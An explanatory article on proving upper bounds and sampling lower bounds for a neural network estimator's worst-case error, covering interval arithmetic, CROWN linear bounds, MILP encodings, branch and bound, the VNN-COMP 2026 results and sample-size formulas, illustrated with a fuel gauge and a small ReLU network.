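# Proven upper bounds and sampled lower bounds on a neural network's worst-case estimation error

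## The worst-case error of an estimator, and what it means to bound it

A neural network estimator is a trained network that computes a physical quantity from sensor readings, such as the mass of fuel in an aircraft's tank from the pressures at several points inside it. It is a regression network, meaning that it outputs a number rather than a category, and that number is nearly always slightly wrong. Its worst-case error is the largest error it can make under any of the conditions it may meet. This error matters wherever a single bad estimate can do harm, but it is hard to compute. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) note in *E-Globe* that, for the most common type of network, even deciding whether the output can cross a given limit is an NP-complete problem. No known method stays fast on every such problem as the networks grow.

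Engineers therefore bound the worst-case error from above and below. Formal verification, a family of methods for analyzing the network itself mathematically, can prove an upper bound that the error never exceeds. Testing finds errors that the network does make, and the largest of these is a lower bound on the true maximum.

### From the tank to the reading and back

A car's fuel gauge is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and a single pressure sensor sits at one end of it. On a slope the petrol runs towards the sensor or away from it, which makes the reading up to 4 litres too high or too low. Electrical noise shifts it by up to 1 litre more. (All these numbers are invented.)

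Call z the number of litres in the tank and w the slope, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Together they make up the *state* x = (z, w), the variables of the world that determine the reading. The driver only wants z, but w belongs to the state all the same, because it changes the reading. The *forward model* f gives the reading y for any state x and any noise value ν:

y = f(x, ν) = z + 4w + ν

The *uncertainty set* is the bounded set of states and noise values that a claim is meant to cover. Here it is 0 ≤ z ≤ 50, −1 ≤ w ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ ν ≤ 1.

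*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation for an aircraft fuel gauge with four state variables and twelve noisy readings. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the paper cuts off each noise variable at three standard deviations to get a bounded set. This range contains 99.73% of each variable's probability, and the guarantee applies only when every noise variable is within its range.

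The estimator, written NN, has to turn y back into litres. A layered network does this in stages. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a simple bent function; training consists of choosing the weights and constants. The usual bent function is the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Two such units are enough for the car:

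NN(y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 50)

A reading between 0 and 50 passes through unchanged, a reading of −3 becomes 0, and a reading of 54 becomes 54 − 4 = 50. Useful networks have hundreds or thousands of these units, but their graphs are also made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and verifiers rely on this structure.

### The worst case and the average

The worst-case error, written e*, is the largest distance between the true quantity and the estimate:

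e* = max |z − NN(f(x, ν))|

The maximum runs over every state x and every noise value ν in the uncertainty set. For the car, the maximum error is 5 litres. With 20 litres in the tank, the worst slope and the worst noise, the reading and the estimate are both 25 litres.

More training would not help, because a reading of 25 can come from 20 litres or from 30, and any estimator that sees only this sensor must be off by at least 5 litres in one of the two cases. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) includes this ambiguity in its definition of error. Each input has a set of true values that could have produced it, and the error at that input is the distance from the estimate to the farthest of them. So e* depends on both the sensors and the network, and a large value may call for another sensor rather than another network.

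Developers more often quote the average error on a test set, examples that they keep out of training. If every fuel level, slope and noise value in the uncertainty set is equally likely, the car's gauge has an average error of about 2 litres. This average is useful, but it does not determine the worst-case error of 5 litres.

The gap between a typical error and a bad one can be much larger. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated networks that compute partly with light and searched for the optical settings within tolerance that raised the error most. In models trained without such misalignments, the error rose to between 3.7 and 39.9 times its value on correctly set hardware. Large errors can also be confined to a small part of the state space. For a network that locates a camera above a road, Yang and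 Rinard could guarantee a sideways error below 2.65 units over 99% of the states, but only below 12.66 units over all of them.

Ordinary training reduces the average error, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the maximum. Some researchers therefore include the maximum in the training target. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes networks that imitate equations of motion, trained to minimise the mean error over a batch of samples combined with a small weight on the largest error. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, minimises the largest error directly, repeatedly adding the points where the network does worst to its training data. Both methods still require finding the maximum error after training.

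### A bound from below and a bound from above

Write s for the largest error among the points that someone has tried, and u for a number that a verifier has proved the error never exceeds. Then

s ≤ e* ≤ u

The left-hand inequality needs almost no argument. Pick a state and a noise value, compute the reading, run the network, and compare. If the estimate is wrong by 4.6 litres, the maximum is at least 4.6 litres, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the calculation. One bad input is a complete proof. It makes no difference to the proof how the tester came upon that input, whether by drawing at random, by following gradients uphill or by luck. Further tests can raise s, but no number of them turns it into an upper bound. (How much a *random* sample reveals about the errors it missed is a question for statistics.)

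The right-hand inequality covers infinitely many inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test checks one input vector, while a verifier must cover the whole admissible set. Even a million tests of the fuel gauge would leave infinitely many slopes unchecked between any two tested slopes.

An estimator's error can be larger between tested inputs than at any of them. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) give an example in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, and blended clear images with degraded ones at settings from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog or full low sun). For one network, the steady steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun. The error peaked at intermediate settings, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance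 at 0.41 for fog and 1.87 times at 0.60 for low sun. The network would have passed a check at only 0 and 1 in both conditions, but in the simulator it left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun.

A verifier handles the infinitely many inputs by working on whole sets of them at once, usually with simplified approximations of the network that may overestimate the error but never underestimate it. A method is *sound* if its upper bound is never below the true maximum, however far above it the bound may be. In the fuel example, the true amount and the estimate both lie between 0 and 50 litres, so the error cannot exceed 50 litres. That bound is sound but too loose to be useful.

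The gap u − s measures how closely the two numbers bound e*. It is the sum of e* − s, the amount by which the tests fell short of the maximum, and u − e*, the amount by which the proven bound exceeds it. Without knowing e*, one can't say how much each contributes. A gap of 3 litres might come entirely from insufficient testing or entirely from a loose proof.

If a test produced an error above u, there would also have to be a mistake in the verifier, the forward model or the test itself. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026), which studies networks that track the state of a moving system, compares the certified bound with observed errors for two simulated oscillators. The bound lies above the errors on the runs shown, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a handful of runs could easily miss a mistake.

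The verification literature often reverses the labels "upper" and "lower". Li and colleagues, for instance, look for the *smallest* value of a safety margin, so a concrete input gives an upper bound on that minimum and the proof gives a lower bound.

### Deciding whether a tolerance holds

In practice the question is seldom "what is e*?" but "does the error stay within T?", where T is a tolerance from a specification. The two bounds answer it by a short rule:

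- If u ≤ T, the requirement holds for the whole uncertainty set.
- If s > T, the requirement fails, and the input that gave s shows how.
- If s ≤ T < u, the question stays open.

Suppose testers of the car's gauge have found an error of 4.6 litres, and a verifier has proved an upper bound of 5.4 litres. The true worst-case error is 5 litres, though in practice nobody would know that.

| Tolerance T (litres) | Comparison | Verdict | Truth, given e* = 5 |
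|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | u = 5.4 ≤ 6.0 | proved | holds |
| 5.2 | 4.6 ≤ 5.2 < 5.4 | undecided | holds |
| 4.8 | 4.6 ≤ 4.8 < 5.4 | undecided | fails |
| 4.0 | s = 4.6 > 4.0 | refuted | fails |

The engineer cannot tell the middle rows apart, yet their right answers are opposite. Most people readily accept that passing every test (s ≤ T) is not proof. It is easier to mistake a proved bound above the tolerance (u > T) for evidence of a fault. In one case, Ghalan and colleagues got a bound of 1.07 times the tolerance when they cut the dial's range into four pieces and bounded each separately. Narrower pieces give tighter bounds for the same network, and the team settled on sixteen. An engineer with an undecided case can search harder for a bad input, which may raise s above T, or use more computation on the proof, which may bring u down to T.

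Verification tools give the same three answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and refuted 1,182, which left 209 without a correct verdict. Most of these properties concern classifiers, so the proportions don't carry over to estimators, but the contest's rules are still relevant because they follow the asymmetry between the two bounds. A tool that claims a violation must supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. Tools supply no comparable evidence for a proof, and the organisers list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

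### Near one known input, or over the whole domain

Much of the verification literature bounds something narrower than e*. The standard property is *local robustness*, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the network's answer staying the same for every input within a given radius of a reference input. For an estimator, this means that small changes to one known set of readings change the estimate by no more than a stated amount.

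Such a claim may cover very little, as the car example shows. On a test drive on level ground, the tank holds 25 litres and the gauge reads exactly 25. If the reading shifts by at most 1 litre, the estimate stays within 1 litre of the truth. This can be proved even though the gauge's worst-case error is 5 litres, because the claim doesn't cover slopes or any other fuel level. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) gives local guarantees of this kind for an engine sensor. Each one bounds the error within a set of disturbed readings around an input whose correct output is already known.

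Some claims fall in between. One of the contest's problems concerns a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. A few of the problem's properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges, with no reference input. Another set of problems, on safety certificates for control systems, covers the entire state space, and its proposers point out that most existing benchmarks do not.

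*Global robustness* requires a network to be stable between all pairs of nearby inputs across a domain, and it is far harder to prove than local robustness. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that local tools handle thousands of neurons, while earlier global tools managed tens at most. Its own tool reaches networks with 500 ReLUs. A globally robust network can still be wrong. For example, a fuel gauge stuck at 25 litres is perfectly stable, but its worst-case error is 25 litres.

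Yang and Rinard's main objection to robustness as a standard of correctness is that it specifies the right answer only at the labelled centre of each region. A claim about e* requires a true value for every input in the domain. The forward model supplies these values because each reading in the calculation comes from a state that contains the quantity the estimator should have returned.

The forward model also determines which sensor readings the error bound must cover. A reading that no amount of fuel at any angle could produce has no corresponding true fuel mass, so the estimation error is undefined there. If each sensor could vary independently over its full range, a tank with several pressure sensors would give a box made up mostly of such impossible readings. Ghalan and colleagues raise the same difficulty with images, where a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night scene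 also includes pictures that no camera could take.

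## Proof: how a verifier computes an upper bound

Current verifiers combine four techniques to compute an upper bound: interval arithmetic, linear bounds, an exact encoding of the network as an optimisation problem, and branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier parts. These techniques can give very different bounds for the same network, and an estimator with two ReLUs is enough to show why.

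Suppose a quantity z lies between −1 and 1, and a sensor reads it with a noise ν of at most 0.1 in either direction:

y = z + ν

NN(y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

When y is positive, the first ReLU outputs y and the second outputs 0. When y is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −y, which the minus sign turns back into y. The network therefore returns the reading unchanged, so its error is the noise and e* = 0.1.

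A verifier doesn't start from that observation. It starts from the weights and the ranges of z and ν, and has to bound the signed error

e = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − z

The verifier only needs an upper bound on e to bound the absolute error. Reversing the signs of z and ν reverses the sign of e, so any upper bound on e is also an upper bound on −e.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, working from the input to the output. For the example:

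1. y = z + ν lies between −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 and 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. So does −y.
2. ReLU(y) lies between 0 and 1.1. So does ReLU(−y).
3. ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) lies between 0 − 1.1 = −1.1 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.
4. Subtracting z, which lies between −1 and 1, leaves e between −2.1 and 2.1.

The verified upper bound is 2.1, or 21 times the true maximum. A gauge that always showed 0 would have a worst-case error of only 1.

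The bound is sound because each step produces an interval that contains every value the operation could give. For a layer with many inputs, the verifier finds the highest value of a weighted sum by taking the upper end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. It does the reverse to find the lowest value.

The bound becomes loose in steps 3 and 4. An error of 2.1 would need ReLU(y) = 1.1 and z = −1 at the same time, but ReLU(y) only reaches 1.1 when z = 1. The intervals give the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives a simpler example. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two intervals gives −4 to 4, but the actual sum is 2x₁, which lies between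 −2 and 2.

Overestimates in one layer's bounds carry over into the next layer's. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, note that interval bounds weaken exponentially with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* divided networks between two GPUs and therefore had to use interval bounds for some hidden layers. The resulting output bounds differed from those computed with linear bounds throughout by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. They were still sound in both networks.

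### Linear bounds

The remedy is to express each bound as a linear function of the inputs, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, the version that most current tools build on.

Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need attention. Take a ReLU whose input a lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above it. (The literature usually writes u for the upper end, but u is already the verified bound here.) Two straight lines enclose the ReLU over that range:

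αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ h(a − l)/(h − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, from 0 at a = l to h at a = h. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If the range of a doesn't include zero, the ReLU is a straight line on that range, so the verifier can represent it exactly.

In the example, both ReLUs have inputs between −1.1 and 1.1, so the upper line is 0.5a + 0.55. Take α = 0.5 for the lower line. Then:

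1. ReLU(y) has a plus sign in e, so an upper bound on e needs its upper line: ReLU(y) ≤ 0.5y + 0.55.
2. ReLU(−y) has a minus sign, so it needs the lower line: ReLU(−y) ≥ 0.5 × (−y), which means −ReLU(−y) ≤ 0.5y.
3. Adding these gives e ≤ 0.5y + 0.55 + 0.5y − z = y − z + 0.55.
4. Since y = z + ν, the z cancels: e ≤ ν + 0.55.
5. The noise is at most 0.1, so e ≤ 0.65.

This bound is less than a third of the interval bound, entirely because of the cancellation in step 4.

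*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general procedure. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU it substitutes the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient, and at each weighted sum it multiplies the coefficients through. When it reaches the inputs, it has one linear function that lies above the error everywhere in the uncertainty set. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the function larger. The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Zhang and colleagues could certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

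The lines depend on l and h, so the verifier first needs a range for the input of every ReLU. In the example, interval arithmetic gives these ranges exactly, because the ReLUs act directly on the reading. For deeper layers, a verifier can run the same backward pass for each hidden unit in turn, or save time by using the looser ranges from interval arithmetic.

The bound is sound because the upper line is never below the ReLU and the lower line is never above it, so each substitution can only raise the upper bound on e. CROWN applies the same idea to smooth functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the lines. The tutorial by Li and colleagues extends it to sines and products, which lets a verifier include a sensor's equations.

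The slope α affects the tightness of the bound but not its soundness. With α left open, the calculation above becomes

e ≤ (α − 0.5)z + (α + 0.5)ν + 0.55

This gives 1.1 with α = 0, 1.2 with α = 1, and 0.65 with α = 0.5. Plain CROWN sets α to either 0 or 1 for each ReLU by a fixed rule, so it would not use the best slope here. An older method, Fast-Lin, would use it because it always makes the two lines parallel. But on the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN's guarantees were up to 26% stronger than Fast-Lin's.

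Since neither rule is always better, *Fast and Complete* (2020) adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, a method known as α-CROWN. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point and the bound will still be proven.

No choice of slope brings the example's upper bound below 0.65. The remaining looseness comes from the point y = 0, where ReLU(y) is 0 but the upper line allows values up to 0.55.

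### An exact encoding

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU exactly in this form. Write a for its input, again between l and h, and t for its output. A switch d says whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0):

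- t ≥ 0
- t ≥ a
- t ≤ h·d
- t ≤ a − l(1 − d)
- d is 0 or 1

If d = 1, the last inequality becomes t ≤ a. Together with t ≥ a, this gives t = a, and t ≥ 0 then requires a ≥ 0. If d = 0, the third inequality becomes t ≤ 0. Together with t ≥ 0, this gives t = 0, and t ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. The constraints therefore hold exactly when t = ReLU(a).

For the example, let t₁ be the output of ReLU(y) and t₂ the output of ReLU(−y), with switches d₁ and d₂. The verifier maximises t₁ − t₂ − z subject to:

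- −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, −0.1 ≤ ν ≤ 0.1 and y = z + ν
- t₁ ≥ 0, t₁ ≥ y, t₁ ≤ 1.1d₁, t₁ ≤ y + 1.1(1 − d₁)
- t₂ ≥ 0, t₂ ≥ −y, t₂ ≤ 1.1d₂, t₂ ≤ −y + 1.1(1 − d₂)
- d₁ and d₂ are each 0 or 1

The switches have four possible settings. If d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, then y ≥ 0 and t₁ − t₂ = y. If d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, then y ≤ 0 and again t₁ − t₂ = y. If the switches are equal, y and the output must both be 0. The error is ν in all four cases, so its maximum is 0.1.

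Sosnin and Tsay set up the worst-case error of a neural network controller in the same way. Their network imitates a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They encode both controllers in one program and maximise the difference between the two outputs.

A completed MILP has no looseness, provided that l and h are valid. If h were too small, the constraint t ≤ h·d would forbid outputs that the network really produces, and the "maximum" could fall below e*. Ranges that are too wide do no such harm to the final answer, but they slow the solver down, because a solver doesn't try every setting of the switches. It begins by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. Eliminating d from the two constraints that contain it gives

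t ≤ h(a − l)/(h − l)

This is CROWN's upper line. The relaxed program for the example has a maximum of 0.65, the same number that the best slopes gave. The two match because, as Sosnin and Tsay point out, fully optimised α-CROWN bounds equal those of this relaxation.

If the only known bounds on y were −10 and 10, the upper line would be 0.5y + 5 and the relaxed maximum would be 5.1, although the exact answer would still be 0.1. Tools therefore try to tighten l and h before they start the main problem. Tjeng and colleagues compute quick interval bounds first and solve linear programs only for the ReLUs whose input range still includes zero. When they skipped the interval step, the average preparation time on one image classifier rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds.

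### Branch and bound

A solver gets from the relaxed answer to the exact one by dividing the problem into cases. It bounds each case, divides again wherever the bound is too loose, and takes the largest bound as the bound for the whole problem. This bound is sound because every input belongs to at least one case.

One split is enough for the example:

- If y ≥ 0, then ReLU(y) = y and ReLU(−y) = 0, so e = y − z = ν ≤ 0.1.
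- If y ≤ 0, then ReLU(y) = 0 and ReLU(−y) = −y, so e = 0 − (−y) − z = y − z = ν ≤ 0.1.

The larger of the two bounds is 0.1, which equals e*. Both ReLUs are linear within each case, so the linear bounds are exact. The split helps interval arithmetic much less. When y ≥ 0, interval arithmetic gives a network output of at most 1.1 and a z of at least −0.1, so its bound is still 1.2.

| Method | Upper bound on the error |
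|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1.1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on the sign of y | 0.1 |

A verifier can also split the range of each input, which is often practical when there are only a few inputs. Suppose it cuts the range of z in half. For z between −1 and 0, the reading runs from −1.1 to 0.1, so both ReLUs still bend within that range. But the upper line for ReLU(y) is now only 0.092 above it at y = 0, and with suitable slopes the bound falls from 0.65 to about 0.19. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry.

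How much a cut lowers the bound depends on which input is cut. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes two rules for choosing. The first cuts the input with the widest range, which here is z. The second multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, and cuts the input with the largest product. In the bound e ≤ ν + 0.55, the coefficient of z is 0, so the second rule would cut ν and lower the bound only to about 0.62. The tutorial recommends the second rule in most cases but warns that it does not always help, and the two-ReLU network is evidently one of the exceptions.

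Splitting on a ReLU adds a condition such as y ≥ 0, which cuts across the box of inputs, but the quick way of maximising a linear function only works on the whole box. Older tools solved a linear program for every case. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) avoids these linear programs by adding a term βy to the upper bound, with β zero or positive. The term never lowers the bound where y ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid for that case, and a positive β lowers it where y < 0, which can stop these irrelevant inputs from inflating the maximum. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps, as it does α.

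For instance, take the case y ≥ 0 and bound the error in the other direction, z − NN(y). Suppose the verifier has set ReLU(y) = y but still uses the old upper line for ReLU(−y), which is 0.55 − 0.5y. The bound is then z − 1.5y + 0.55. Its maximum over the whole box is 1.2, at z = −1 and ν = −0.1, but y = −1.1 there, so the point is outside the case. Adding 0.5y, which is nonnegative in this case, gives the valid bound 0.55 − ν, with a maximum of 0.65. If the verifier also updates the range of −y, ReLU(−y) becomes 0 throughout the case and the bound drops to 0.1.

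### Stopping early

A large problem may need too many splits to finish in the time available. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound, because each unfinished case already has one. The largest bound across all cases, finished and unfinished, holds for the error over the whole uncertainty set, and further splitting can only lower it.

The solver also collects concrete solutions as it goes, meaning settings of z and ν at which it knows the network's actual error. The best of them is a lower bound on e*, exactly like the result of a test. In the example, the relaxed program reaches its maximum of 0.65 at z = −0.1 and ν = 0.1. Running the real network at that point gives a reading of 0, an estimate of 0 and an error of 0.1. A solver stopped before its first split could therefore report

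0.1 ≤ e* ≤ 0.65

The relaxation causes this entire gap, since 0.1 is already the true maximum, but the solver can't prove that until it has done the split.

A *complete* verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time, while an *incomplete* one, such as CROWN without splitting, may remain undecided however long it runs. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Unlike an incomplete verifier, though, it can settle more questions when given a longer limit.

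### From yes-or-no answers to a maximum

Many verifiers take a threshold from the user rather than return a maximum. They verify the threshold, falsify it with a counterexample or run out of time. Binary search over thresholds can turn these answers into an upper bound.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use such a search on networks that predict economical settings for a power grid. They want the largest amount by which a prediction can violate an operating limit. Their algorithm keeps two marks, L and U. L starts at 0 and U at a high initial value, and each round tests the threshold halfway between them:

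- If the answer is "verified", U falls to the threshold.
- If the answer is "falsified", L rises to the violation at the counterexample.
- If time runs out, L rises to the threshold.

The search ends when the marks are close together or the total time runs out, and it returns U. If U started at a valid upper bound, it is always a proved upper bound, because the search lowers it only to values the verifier has proved.

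L has no such guarantee. It is a real lower bound after a counterexample, because the network's error on that input reaches L. If the verifier timed out instead, L is only a threshold that it could neither prove nor refute. Raising L after a timeout moves the search to higher thresholds, which are easier to prove, but doesn't show that the network's error is ever that large.

The two-ReLU network shows how inaccurate L can be. Suppose U starts at 2.1, from interval arithmetic, and the time limit allows linear bounds with the best slopes but no splitting. The verifier can then prove any threshold of 0.65 or more. It times out on lower thresholds, except those under 0.1, where a counterexample exists.

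| Round | Threshold | Answer | L afterwards | U afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | verified | 0 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 0.525 | timeout | 0.525 | 1.050 |
| 3 | 0.788 | verified | 0.525 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.656 | verified | 0.525 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 0.591 | timeout | 0.591 | 0.656 |

After five rounds, L and U are less than 0.07 apart and both near 0.6, but the true worst-case error is 0.1. The search has converged on the smallest bound the verifier can prove, so the small gap between L and U does not show that the bound is tight.

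Giraud and colleagues describe the loop as narrowing the interval around the true worst-case violation, but this is only guaranteed if no query times out. They return U alone, which is the right choice. Anyone who also wants a lower bound can get one by separately recording the largest error at any counterexample. Testing some low thresholds would also help, because the search never goes back below a threshold that timed out. In the example, a query at 0.05 could have produced a counterexample with an error of up to 0.1.

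### The cost of an exact answer

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound rarely visits more than a tiny fraction of these patterns, but no known method guarantees so few visits for every network.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set from the 2026 verification contest that translates such puzzles into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the conditions hold, and another stays at or below 0 only if every input is exactly 0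 or 1. Deciding whether both can happen at once solves the puzzle. A verifier that was exact and always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

So unless such a method exists, every exact verifier must be slow on some networks, and branch and bound can take exponential time. Interval arithmetic and CROWN always finish quickly because they compute only a sound upper bound, but that bound is looser.

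The worst case is also a poor guide to how hard a typical problem is. Four tools in the contest solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs in 2017 because most of the ReLUs were always on or always off within the small region around each image, and such ReLUs need no switch. On the image classifier mentioned above, their solver visited an average of 1.91 cases per image, with a median of zero.

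That efficiency depends on tight ranges. When Tjeng and colleagues computed l and h for all possible images instead of the small region in question, the average number of cases rose to about 650, and the time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. A claim about an estimator's worst-case error has to cover the whole uncertainty set, so the verifier can't rely on a small region to keep the ReLUs fixed.

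### What GPUs changed, and what verifiers now handle

General-purpose MILP solvers make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Linear bound propagation runs well on GPUs because it is mostly matrix multiplication. *Fast and Complete* used it to bound the cases in branch and bound, and was up to five times faster than the best verifiers of 2020. Each bound may be looser than one from a linear program, but the verifier can make many more splits in the same time.

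*Beta-CROWN* then removed the need for linear programs after a split. The tool that combines these methods, α,β-CROWN, can bound tens of thousands of cases at once, according to the tutorial by Li and colleagues. It still uses the exact MILP encoding for smaller networks, with ranges from α-CROWN. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 contest, where ten of the thirteen entrants ran on a GPU machine. It decided 3,164 properties, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 using similar techniques. Its developers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

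The contest also gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison understates what linear bounds can prove, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some problem sets excluded properties that plain CROWN could prove. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and the winner proved 139.

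ACAS Xu is also a good measure of progress. Each of its networks has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. In the original 2017 work, verifying a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 properties within a time limit of about two minutes per property.

Ladner and colleagues list networks with anywhere from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. A selection shows what the winning tool could do:

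| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What a typical property covers | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | changes to one set of readings | 62 of 62 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | changes to one pattern of demand | 68 of 69 |
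| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the entire state space | 12 of 12 |

A network's size alone does not reliably predict how hard its properties are to verify. The winner decided every property of the largest network, but only 38 of 60 in a set built from six smaller image classifiers. The set's proposer had deliberately included properties that the same tool had previously failed to decide in 1,000 seconds.

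Memory is another limit, because the weights, the coefficients of the linear bounds and the slopes α have to fit on the GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* split the weights of wide networks across two GPUs, which cut peak memory on each by 34–39% without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the slopes took up most of the memory, and this method doesn't split them.

For worst-case estimation error, the region in the table matters more than the number of parameters. The properties for networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs mostly concerned small changes to one known input, while the certificates that covered an entire state space were for networks with at most six inputs. In 2025, Giraud and colleagues computed bounds over the whole input domain of a network that takes the demand at 503 points of a grid as input. It is the largest of their networks, which have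 three hidden layers of at most 250 units.

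## Random samples: what the largest observed error shows

The largest error among the tested points, s, is a lower bound on e* no matter how the tester chose the points. If the tester draws the states and noise values independently and at random, s also limits how common larger errors can be. Sidrane and colleagues drew 63,000 such samples at each fuel level for their aircraft fuel gauge.

### How common larger errors can be

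Suppose the tester makes N independent draws from one probability distribution over the uncertainty set. Pick a small fraction ε, and let t be the error that exactly a fraction ε of the distribution exceeds. Then:

1. One draw has an error of at most t with probability 1 − ε.
2. All N draws have errors of at most t with probability (1 − ε)^N.
3. If even one draw has an error above t, then s is above t, so less than a fraction ε of the distribution has an error larger than s.

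The claim "at most a fraction ε of the distribution has an error larger than s" can therefore fail only in the case described in step 2. Call the probability of that failure δ. The claim then holds with confidence 1 − δ, where

(1 − ε)^N = δ, which gives N ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε

With N = 63,000 and 99% confidence, ε is 1 − 0.01^(1/63,000), or about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, so at most about one draw in 13,700 would produce an error larger than the largest observed. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion samples.

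| Fraction ε | Samples for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 20,713 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the required number of samples N, but dividing the fraction ε by ten multiplies N by ten. N doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

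The 99% means that if many testers each drew 63,000 points, about 99 in 100 of them would get an s for which the claim is true. It is not the probability that this network is safe, which would also depend on how likely the network was to be safe before the test.

### A spike that the samples miss

The formula limits how *often* a larger error occurs, and says nothing about how large it is. The two-ReLU estimator from the previous section can be modified to make this plain. It reads a quantity z between −1 and 1 with noise ν of at most 0.1, returns the reading y unchanged, and has a worst-case error of 0.1. Add three more ReLUs to its output, with w = 10⁻⁶:

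5,000,000 × [ReLU(y − 0.5 + w) − 2 ReLU(y − 0.5) + ReLU(y − 0.5 − w)]

This expression is zero except for readings within a millionth of y = 0.5, where it rises to a peak of 5. The worst-case error is now 5.1.

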